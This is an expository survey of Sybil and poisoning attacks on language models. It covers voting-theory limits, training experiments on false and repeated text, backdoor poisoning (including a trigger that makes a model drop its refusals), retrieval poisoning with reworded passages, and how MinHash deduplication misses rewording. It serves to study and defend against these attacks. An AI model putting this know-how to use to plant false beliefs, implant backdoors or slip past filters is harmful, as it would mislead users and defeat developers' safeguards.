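Voting theory gives a bleaker result. A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes. Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that all false-name-proof rules have the same form if they also treat all options alike and never make a voter regret taking part. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters don't all agree.

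With two options, then, the size of the majority makes no difference unless the vote is unanimous. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that even a vote of 100 to 1 leads to a coin toss. In the running example, the result would be a coin toss between A and B whether the operator had eight pages or eight thousand. The same would happen if thousands of honest pages supported A and one crank's page supported B.

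Charging for extra votes makes a much better voting rule possible. Wagman and Conitzer set the value of winning at 1 and the cost of each extra vote at c. The best rule then gives the leading option a probability of ½ plus c for each vote of its lead, up to a maximum of 1, and an option with no opposition wins outright. Under this rule, an extra vote never raises a voter's chance of winning by more than it costs. With c at 0.15, an option leading 8 to 5 would win with a probability of 95 percent. As the number of voters grows, close results become rare, so the rule almost always picks the option that an honest majority would pick.

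The rule is only as reliable as its estimate of c, the cost of an identity divided by the attacker's stake. If winning is worth 100 times what an extra domain costs, c is 0.01, and a lead of three raises the probability only from 50 to 53 percent.

Supporters can also manipulate the vote by sharing the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at two each and c is 0.15. If A's two supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each supporter gains 0.30 for a payment of 0.15. A rule that also prevents this must respond much less to the count. By Wagman and Conitzer's formula, an option leading 8 to 5 then has only a 58 percent chance of winning. In very large elections where c is 0.1 and each side has between a third and two thirds of the voters, the rule goes against the majority at least 40 percent of the time.

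These theorems concern voters who want their option to win, and their standard is that cheating must never help. A developer could tolerate a rule under which it helps a little, but neither way of getting an answer from the ideal model comes close to meeting that standard. Picking the most likely answer is majority rule, which is not false-name-proof, and if answers are picked in proportion to their shares, every added page makes its answer more likely to be picked.

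### Epistemic Sybils

Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a preprint dated August 2026, defines a Sybil by what the listener learns from a report rather than by who is speaking. Let Θ stand for the unknown fact, R for the reports a system has already accepted, and Z for a new report. Z is an epistemic Sybil if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, which means that once the system knows R, learning Z should not change its beliefs about Θ.

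This definition does not depend on who owns the sources. If twenty newspapers print the same agency report without checking it, nineteen of the copies are epistemic Sybils, even though nobody has deceived anyone. If one company runs two sites that report two separate measurements, the second report is not an epistemic Sybil. The definition is close to Goldman's ratio of 1, and Bara says that the dangers of dependent evidence were already known. The paper's contribution is to show what a system can and cannot work out when it sees only the reports.

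One result is that if every report derives from the same evidence, the reports together contain no more information about Θ than that evidence did, however many there are. They may still contain more than the first report alone, because a second reader can notice something the first one missed.

Bara also proves that, for reports of any given accuracy, no rule can reliably tell a copy from an independent confirmation by reading the two reports alone. If sources are right 60 percent of the time, two matching reports justify 69.2 percent confidence when they are independent and 60 percent when one is a copy. A rule that sees only the reports must give the same number in both cases, so it will be off by at least 4.6 percentage points in one of them.

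A developer with some outside information can do better. Suppose that the eight B pages in the running example share a hosting account, and the developer puts the chance that one party owns them all at 50 percent. Eight independent sources of such modest reliability would seldom agree, least of all when five others contradict them, so the thirteen answers are about 167 times as probable if the eight pages have one owner as if they are independent. Averaging over both possibilities gives odds of 4.9 to 1 for A, almost the same as if the developer were certain that the pages had one owner. The calculation is fair only because the suspicion came from the hosting account. A developer who suspected pages merely because they agreed could dismiss any consensus, including a true one.

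For numerical estimates, Bara works out how quickly extra reports lose their value. Suppose a source measures Θ with some error and each report of the source adds its own error. Let ρ be the share of a report's total variance that comes from the source. Then m reports are worth m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent ones. If ρ is 1, the reports are exact copies and together worth only one. If ρ is 0.5, 32 reports are worth just under two, and no number of reports is worth more than two. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it applies only loosely to pages that say A or B, but it suggests that eight related pages are worth as much as five independent ones only if ρ is below about 0.09.

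Bara then ran a simulation in which source errors and reading errors were equally large. It compared two methods of combining reports: one accounted for which reports shared a source, and a naive one treated them all as independent. Each method gave a range that was supposed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With one report, both ranges did. With 32 reports from a single source, the first method's range still did, but the naive method's range had become far too narrow and contained the true value only 38 percent of the time. This result confirms the algebra, but it was almost guaranteed because the simulated errors followed the model's assumptions.

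In a harder test, Bara had a small, real language model read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies, so that it couldn't know the answers from training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly and the other two as a percentage and a growth rate, and the model had to work out the total. Across 300 companies, the naive method's range contained the true revenue 94 percent of the time with one report and 26 percent with 32 reports on the same memo. The informed method stayed between 85 and 94 percent. When Bara kept the number of reports at 16 but gave each report its own memo, both methods scored about 93 percent, so the harm came from shared sources and not from the number of reports.

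The informed method fell short of 95 percent mainly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. The correlation between its reading errors was 0.72. After Bara corrected for this correlation, the range contained the true value 94 to 95 percent of the time. Bara tried this only after seeing the simpler method fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

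In a final test, a program grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations and counted each group once. Bara varied the wording and the number of sources separately. Changing the wording changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while increasing the sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. The explanations came from artificial templates designed to make wording conflict with origin, so the test shows that such a program can fail badly, but not how often it would fail on ordinary text.

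The proofs carry over to web pages better than the measurements do. The limit on repeated evidence and the impossibility of always recognising a copy hold for reports of any kind, whether people or machines wrote them. The figures of 26 percent and 0.72 come from one small model and one arithmetic task. The language model wrote the reports and Bara's formulas combined them, so the experiment gives no evidence that a model trained on repeated text becomes overconfident as the naive method did. In the running example, with 32 pages for B from one operator and five independent pages for A, the ideal model would give B a probability of 86 percent, while treating all 37 pages as independent would give odds of more than 50,000 to 1 for B.

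Errors may be correlated on the web too. If many unconnected people have the same language model write their pages, the pages may share its mistakes, much as Barnett's chicken experts share a method. A search for Sybils would miss these pages because they have no common owner. On the other hand, people who repeat a text know things that are not in it and sometimes correct it. Bara likewise points out that a language model told only to paraphrase may add new information if it draws on what it learned in training.

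The largest difference is that Bara knew which memo each report was based on. A web page may not name its source, or may name a false one, and Bara acknowledges that people gain from hiding a shared origin once a system rewards independence. An operator could also invent sources by publishing eyewitness accounts from eight people who don't exist. Each account would appear to be based on separate evidence, and the developer would again have to find out who was behind it.

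## Training experiments: do models count texts or weigh sources?

An ideal model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text, regardless of who wrote it. Real models learn from a limited number of examples, often on top of earlier training, and they may respond to style or reputation as well as to how often a claim appears. Researchers test this by training models on text that contradicts itself, or that contradicts what the models learned earlier, and checking which version the models produce. Their papers often call the result a "belief", meaning only that a model gives one statement a higher probability than its rival, or relies on it in answers.

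### Changing the share

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the share of false statements in training text, setting it at 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent. They took Qwen2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and continued their pretraining on statements about 52 simple facts. Each fact had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "puck" and "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The statements came in several styles, from encyclopedia entry to forum post. The team then questioned the models in ten formats and sorted the answers into correct, false and ambiguous.

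| False statements in the corpus | False answers | False answers as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | about 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | about 70% or more |

The last column, calculated from the published ranges, leaves out ambiguous answers. With those excluded, the models' error rate was close to the share of false statements when that share was 10 percent, and only a little below it at 50 percent. The middle column suggests strong resistance at 50 percent because it includes the ambiguous answers, which made up about 25 to 35 percent of the total at nearly every level. These answers matched neither candidate, and in some formats the models rambled or broke the requested layout.

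The models gave the false answer at most about 64 percent of the time, even when the corpus contained no true statements. Their original pretraining is a likely reason, because it included a lot of ordinary text that mentioned hockey pucks.

The corpus was highly artificial because it contained only statements about the tested facts. In a web corpus, false pages might make up half of what people have written about a bridge and still be less than a billionth of the whole. In this experiment the two proportions were the same, so the results cannot show which of them matters. Training on false statements also sharply lowered scores on a test of common sense, much more than the same training on true statements did. After about 1,000 steps, the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into loops and fragments. The paper's abstract says that overall performance did not suffer, which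 is hard to reconcile with these results. A developer would probably notice such damage.

Other evidence also indicates that frequency matters, but suggests that its effect varies between models. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied how often a person's name appeared with a keyword during continued training, then had models choose between two people, only one of whom fitted the question. Greater exposure shifted the choice in the expected direction in all nine runs, but the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model.

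### One false story or many different mistakes

Starting with a pretrained model makes it hard to separate the effects of the new text from those of the old. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) avoided this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed a single false rule.

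Measuring the result is harder than it looks. A common test checks whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Suppose, though, that an error can take ten forms. A model that merely follows the shares will give 50 percent to the correct answer and 5 percent to each error, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov counts all the possible errors instead:

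share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each false answer))

On this measure, a model that follows the shares scores 50 percent. With random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0 percent, compared with 77.6 percent on the simpler comparison. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, scored between 54 and 57 percent. With the single false rule, the larger models scored between 49 and 51 percent, which means they followed the shares and showed no preference for correct mathematics.

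Correct answers kept their advantage over random errors even when the errors were in the majority. With four different errors for each correct solution, the correct answer got 36 percent of the probability, though only 20 percent of the solutions were correct. When most solutions followed the same false rule, the model usually preferred the false answer. It did so in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. An ideal model would have preferred the false answer in every pair in both cases, so these models followed the majority somewhat unreliably.

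This matters for the comparison with Sybil attacks because unconnected people who are wrong tend to be wrong in different ways, while one operator can put the same story on every page. A model trained on scattered errors favors the truth by more than its share of the training texts, but an operator's consistent story gets all the influence that its share allows.

Krestnikov found one exception. When a different single-rule error changed only the first multiplication in a solution, models slightly preferred the correct version (55.6 percent to 44.4), and the reason is unclear. The paper also withdraws several claims that an earlier version based on the simpler comparison. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, but a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. When Krestnikov made consistent swaps, such as "Japan" for every "France" and "Tokyo" for every "Paris", models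 showed no preference for the original text.

### Style and reputation

Unlike the experiments above, in which the texts on each side differed only in what they said, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) varied the style in *Formality is Favored* and kept the numbers equal. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Five texts in one style supported the first biography, and five in another style supported the second. After fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on all the texts, they checked which biography got the higher probability.

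LLaMA-2-7B favored newspaper style over social-media style in 60.7 percent of cases on average, ranging from 77.6 percent for birth dates to 52.5 percent for employers. It also favored newspapers over novels, but newspapers and scientific reports tied. It favored good spelling over bad spelling in 59.5 percent of cases. The preference for newspapers over social media was much stronger in Pythia-6.9B, at 77.3 percent, and it grew with model size within the Pythia family. The preference for newspapers didn't come from a match in style between the training text and the test, because newspapers still beat novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel.

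The number of texts cannot explain these results, since each side had five. But the effect is modest, and because the numbers were always equal, the experiment does not show how many social-media posts would outweigh one newspaper article.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour texts with features that suggest they will agree with other texts. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and began each biography with the name of the newspaper it came from. For some people, additional texts with no named source supported the A version over the B version by up to nine to one. For the others, there was only one report from an A newspaper and one from a B newspaper, and the two disagreed. The model came to prefer the A version for these people too, although nothing in the texts about them favoured it. When the additional texts were split evenly between the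 two versions, the model showed no preference.

The model could also learn to judge reliability from a mark other than a name. In another test, every biography came from the same publication, and the only sign of reliability was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The team could also reverse the preference for newspapers over novels by making most of the other texts agree with the novels. These models therefore weighed sources, but they had learned the weights by counting agreement. An operator who controlled most of the texts on many subjects could in principle influence which sources the model favours on others.

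Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect even when the model had less information about its sources. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a Pythia model of 2.8 billion weights on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the second never did. In a later stage, the model saw new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions that could confirm them. It learned more from those with the reliable tag.

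The difference was small, and the model still learned some of the unreliable source's content. But a tag's good record could matter more than whether a particular definition was true. In one variation, the first tag was right 95 percent of the time and the second was wrong 95 percent of the time. The model then relied more on the first source's false definitions than on the second source's true ones, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

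A publisher could therefore use a record of accurate text to give a false claim more weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of something similar, that "consistent-seeming support" for a conspiracy theory might poison a model. If training on real corpora works the same way, an operator who wanted many trusted identities would have to build a long record of accuracy for each, which would give some protection against Sybils that are easy to create. The protection would be weaker if the model relied on style instead of identity, since anyone can imitate a newspaper's style.

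How a model treats an unfamiliar name may matter more, because a bad record offers little protection if the source can drop its name and start again. In one direct test of the aliases, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the tag with the perfect record. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages of training. The result is too unstable to rely on, but it leaves open whether a new source starts with less influence than an established one.

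### Warnings that models overlook

Both studies used small models that are now several generations old. Newer work on how models handle information about a source is less encouraging. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true.

In one example, the documents said that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the warning many times or came from a supposedly unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy site. Stating the correct fact worked better than a warning, but when documents added that Noah Lyles had won the race, and corrected the other claims in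 the same way, the models still gave the false version about 40 percent of the time on average.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on source tags. One possible explanation is that the model could learn each tag's record from hundreds of examples, whereas it would have to apply a warning to the rest of the document. The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. A model can learn less from an unreliable source than from a reliable one and still learn a good deal from it.

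Some informal tests suggest that the type of warning matters. *gabeorosan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that fine-tuned models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim, reduced the document's effect significantly. These are one person's early results, but they fit the idea that models respond best to marks of reliability like those in their earlier training text. Developers are probably safer removing a document known to be false than keeping it with a label.

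### Why a backdoor is not a majority

The best-known result on poisoned training text seems to show that the poisoned share of a corpus doesn't matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training corpus, in which gibberish followed a chosen trigger phrase, to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but with 100 the attack failed.

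The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models had much more clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Previous studies had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

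The poisoned documents had no clean documents to compete with, so this result doesn't show that 250 pages can outvote the rest of the web. Honest writers have no reason to use the trigger phrase, and therefore no clean document shows the model what should follow it. For the ideal model, only shares of the texts containing the phrase matter, and the attacker wrote all of those texts. The model therefore gives gibberish a probability of 100 percent after the phrase, however many other documents the corpus contains.

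The share would also be 100 percent with a single poisoned document, so it can't explain why 100 documents were too few. A real model needs repeated examples to learn a pattern, and for this pattern the number was between 100 and 250. Souly and colleagues therefore measured how many examples it takes to teach a model something that no other text contradicts.

One of their fine-tuning experiments separates the two ideas. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in general but to comply when a trigger was present. Each training set contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so counting the responses to harmful requests would have given a tie. The model learned both behaviours, because the trigger marked when each one applied. Increasing the harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

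The attack doesn't depend on multiple identities either, because it doesn't involve a false majority like the one a Sybil attack creates. The documents in the experiment had no authors or domains, and the result would be the same if one party had published them all under one name, as long as they all reached the training corpus. Extra names might help text get past a developer's limit on how much it takes from each site, but they wouldn't make the backdoor more effective.

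Many real subjects fall between the two cases. Thousands of honest pages may name the capital of France, while perhaps none describes a newly invented product. A planted claim about an obscure subject might have so few honest texts against it that it behaves much like a backdoor. The risk then depends more on the number of honest texts about the subject than on the size of the corpus, so a percentage of the whole web is a poor measure of it.

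### Claims that honest text contradicts

Changing an ordinary answer is a better test of outvoting. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried both kinds of attack in similar conditions in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots with instruction tuning and further training on preferred answers. One attack was a backdoor meant to make the models output gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. Another used no trigger and was meant to change the models' answers to 100 comparisons for every user. Half were between products, such as rival brands of printer, and half were between facts, such as the areas of Texas and California.

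For the comparisons, the team made 0.1 percent of the training tokens false or biased. This shifted the models' preferences toward the attacker's choices, and the shift lasted through later training. One chatbot with 7 billion parameters wrongly said that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But overall, the share of comparisons in which a model preferred the attacker's choice was at most about 25 percentage points higher than for an unpoisoned model.

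The attack on ordinary answers used a tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons. It changed only some of the answers. The gibberish backdoor already worked reliably with about the same amount of text, 0.001 percent of the corpus. One would expect this difference if honest text about printers and Texas was counteracting the attack. Zhang and colleagues didn't try smaller budgets for the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much text it takes to change a single answer.

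Researchers who want to control what models know have taken training on single facts much further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of LLaMA-2-7B, on 40,000 documents written by a language model to support one false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

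Training made models treat the plausible falsehoods as true. A model trained to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and factored that temperature into its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The answers of such models mostly still reflected the false fact after researchers told them that their training had included something false, or after another model disputed the fact over several turns. Models given the false fact only in their instructions often dropped it under the same pressure. In tests with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, more reasoning did not remove the false facts.

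The gravity claim was more fragile. The model applied the inverse cube law to physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text about gravity, it identified that law as the error. In general, claims that contradict basic knowledge failed under questioning much more often. Slocum and colleagues also found that marking the documents as false weakened the effect only for these implausible claims, which fits the results on ignored warnings.

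Counting only the pages that answer a question directly would miss this difference. Few web pages mention an inverse cube law, even to deny it, but many describe orbits, tides and satellites in ways that would make no sense if the law were true. Promoting the law conflicts with all of that text, while a false golf tournament result conflicts with little besides reports of the tournament. Well-connected facts therefore have some protection that doesn't depend on identifying anyone, and isolated facts are more exposed.

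The researchers chose to use 40,000 documents, but that number is not a minimum. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same number, at about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens per fact. That is nearly 50 times the amount Souly and colleagues used in their smallest successful backdoor. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text made the false fact less prominent inside the model, but it also changed how much the model's answers agreed with that fact.

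In these experiments, almost all the documents about a given fact gave the false version, and the true version came only from the model's earlier training. The results show that one party can replace a fact the model has learned by adding a large amount of consistent text late in training. They can't show what effect the same text would have had if it had been mixed into the original corpus among honest pages on the same subject.

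### From small models to frontier models

The experiments give conflicting evidence about how frontier models, the leading models of the day, would behave. The preference for newspaper style grew with model size, and the effect of source tags first became noticeable at about one billion weights. If those trends continue, a frontier model would depend less on how many texts make a claim and more on signs of reliability, whether or not those signs are deserved. But the largest model in the hockey-puck experiment gave the most false answers. Each trend is based on only a handful of model sizes, all small by current standards.

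A larger training corpus could also make some false claims harder to plant while leaving simple backdoors as easy as before. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's main mix has roughly six trillion. A corpus that large will usually contain more honest pages about Texas, so an attacker would need more pages with a false figure for the state's area to keep the same share, but the extra text won't add honest uses of a secret trigger.

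Timing is another difficulty. Models in the fine-tuning experiments learned the false text near the end of training, whereas text from the web mostly enters at the start and several further stages follow. When Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text, a backdoor that made it switch languages weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues did put their models through such a process, but those models had received only about 5 percent of the pretraining that their design was meant for.

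Experimenters also usually put the false text directly into the training set. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and repeat the pages they rate highly, so the proportions that reach the model may differ greatly from those on the web. Graf and colleagues' training runs with text from public comments are closer to real development, but they too used models far smaller than the leading ones.

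Outsiders have looked for natural experiments instead. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a member of the research team describes rough early tests with retracted scientific papers. In some cases a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when they were relevant to a question, yet identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. This may reflect a failure to apply the retraction notice, but the training data may also have included copies without the notice, and nobody outside the company could count them.

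Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, in several known amounts, and check which ones persist to the end of training. The same method would work for invented facts. A company could support some facts with a hundred texts each under one name, and others with a hundred texts each under a hundred names, then measure how much the extra names affected what the model learned.

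## Experiments with repeated and reworded copies

Comparing text under one name with text under many takes less compute when the model reads the text just before it answers, because nobody has to train it first. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion weights. Their results concern retrieval rather than training, but they separate the number of sources behind a claim from the number of times the claim appears, which the training experiments did not do.

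### One source printed twice

Schuster and colleagues tested models on invented people, buildings and products, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity, which differed in one detail. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to pick one. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. The change in probability measured the model's preference between the sources. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and showed each pair in both orders, because many models tend to pick a table based on its position.

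The sources were also fictional. When the team combined the models' rankings, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, although they could not check these figures, which appeared only in the prompt.

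The team then set one government table against tables from two social-media users who agreed with each other, or against one user's table shown twice. The shifts below are percentage-point changes, averaged across the models, from the result with one government table and one social-media table.

| Support for the social-media answer | Shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 |
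| Two users, both named above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |

A careful reader would treat the first two cases alike, since the same two users make the same claim in both, and would ignore the second copy in the third. The models instead responded mainly to the number of copies. A second copy of the table shifted their preference by about 28 to 30 points, with or without a new name, while a second name shifted it by only about 4 to 6. All 13 models preferred social media whenever the table appeared twice, but they still preferred the government when it appeared once under two names.

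This suggests that the models respond to the amount of text and that the number of sources has little effect. The models may be able to count sources but have overlooked the second name, which is only a few tokens in a heading beside a whole extra table. In this test, someone who published the same table twice under one name would have gained nearly as much as someone who invented a second person.

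The models also usually chose a table with no source over one with a named source when the unsourced table appeared twice, although they normally preferred the sourced table. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source partly counteracts it.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to be influenced by simple repetition. The instructions reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

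Fine-tuning worked better. The team made two copies of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, and kept one unchanged as a teacher for the other. They gave the teacher each pair of tables once, gave the student the same pair with one table repeated, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The 1,500 training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used new entities with government agencies and social-media users as sources.

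The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in contests between government and social media sources. In contests between a government source and a table without a source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card.

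The remedy has been shown to work only on one small model that chose between tidy tables, and the team does not know whether it would work in more realistic conditions. It also teaches the model to disregard repeated text rather than to count sources. After training, two users with separate tables had about the same influence as two users above one table. Since the second user had counted for little with one table, the trained model probably undervalues a second independent source.

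### The same claim in different words

The repeated tables were identical, but *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, published in July 2026, also tests reworded copies. It compares near-identical passages with "polymorphic" ones, which make the same false claim in different words. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-72B answered 500 real questions after reading ten passages for each. Six passages supported the attacker's answer, two supported the correct one, and two were filler. The model wrote its own answer and could reply that it didn't know.

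| Model's answer | Six near-identical passages | Six reworded passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| "Unknown" or similar | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The reworded passages produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often as the near-identical ones. But the model gave even fewer correct answers with the near-identical passages. With ordinary search results, it answered about 45 percent of the full set of questions correctly. The near-identical copies seem to have disrupted the model's answers without steering it toward the attacker's, although some answers counted as "other" may have been correct, because the scoring program required an exact match.

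The wording mattered even more to the filters. A filter that measured the overlap in words caught all of the near-identical groups and none of the reworded ones. Filters that compared meaning, using numerical summaries of each passage, caught more of the reworded groups but also flagged honest passages on the same topic:

| Setting of the meaning filter | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
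|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Strict | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.8 percent can produce many false alarms, because honest passages on the same topic are common. In a collection with 100 honest pairs for every Sybil group, the medium setting would flag about two honest pairs for each group it caught. A better measure of meaning would not remove this problem, since two accurate accounts of the same event should have similar meanings. Another filter, which flagged text that a small language model could easily predict, caught over 95 percent of both kinds of group. The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate for this filter, and a lot of ordinary prose is also easy to predict.

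### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One extra verbatim copy was enough to reverse a preference in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, but six near-identical copies rarely won in the benchmark. The choice of models does not explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-72B, though the benchmark used a compressed version.

The answer format is part of the explanation. In a forced choice, any probability that the government's answer loses must go to the social-media answer. In an open question, it can also go to "unknown" or to a third answer, as most of it did in the benchmark. Schuster and colleagues tested a version with the option "Can't be answered", but without repeated tables. Most models rarely chose this option, but Qwen2.5-72B gave it a probability of 30 to 40 percent.

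This can't be the whole explanation. Among benchmark answers that matched either the attacker's claim or the truth, still only 20 percent matched the attacker's claim when the passages were near-identical, compared with 54 percent when they were reworded. Prior knowledge probably made the model more likely to answer correctly. The benchmark's questions were about the real world, so the model may have learned some of the answers in training, whereas it had no prior knowledge of Sarah Kim.

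The studies also make different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues compared one copy with two, while the benchmark compares six near-identical passages with six varied ones and has no version with a single false passage. So a second identical copy may add influence, and a reworded copy may add more. If so, models discount repeated wording to some extent but don't detect when passages share a source. This would resemble the program in Bara's test, which grouped reports by wording and almost entirely missed their origin.

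The benchmark's comparison used one model, 500 questions and a fixed ratio of six false passages to two true ones. The benchmark also tested the reworded passages on four other models. With the same ratio and more questions, all five models gave the attacker's answer 16 to 22 percent of the time. Neither study trained a model on the false text, so the results don't show how varied wording affects a model during training.

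### Removing copies from a corpus

Deduplication removes copies before training, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to discount them. The method in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) that needs the least computation removes pages whose web address is already in the collection, but it misses copies of a text on other domains. To catch those copies, a developer has to compare the texts themselves, as the Olmo team did.

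Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. When models trained on such corpora wrote text without a prompt, they copied over 1 percent of their output word for word from the training data. Deduplication cut this copying to about a tenth, and the models needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Because the memorisation result concerns word-for-word copying, it doesn't show how much deduplication weakens a false claim that also appears in other words.

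The usual way to find near-duplicates is MinHash, which the developers of *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, applied to each language separately. It treats a document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the method keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined sequences that both contain. The method repeats this with 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the shared fraction is s, the chance of a match is:

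1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

MinHash has a 92 percent chance of matching two documents that share 80 percent of their five-word sequences. The benchmark's reworded passages shared 32 percent of their words on average. Even if they shared as many five-word sequences, which is unlikely, the chance of a match would be only about 0.15 percent. MinHash is therefore a good defence against mass copying, but it does almost nothing to stop one party from rewording the same claim many times.

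*FineWeb2* kept one document from each cluster of near-duplicates but recorded the cluster's original size, so that documents could be repeated according to that number as an experiment. This could restore some of the influence that copies lose in deduplication. However, cluster size doesn't distinguish a story that fifty editors chose to print from one that a single operator posted fifty times.

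Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their artificial test, but that a real retrieval system should consider the source before removing them. Two agencies that independently confirm a date may well use the same words, and deleting one report would hide the confirmation.

### Participants who agree too closely

Federated learning resembles Douceur's network much more closely than a web corpus does. Many participants, such as phones, train a shared model on their own data and send the changes in its weights to a central server. The server averages these changes without seeing the data, so each participant has something like a vote.

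*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) showed how easily Sybils could win that vote. Ten honest participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, each holding examples of only one digit. An attacker then added false participants holding images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one false participant, the model classified 36 percent of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96 percent, because only one honest participant held examples of 1. The other nine did not help, much as honest pages about other subjects cannot correct a false claim about an obscure one.

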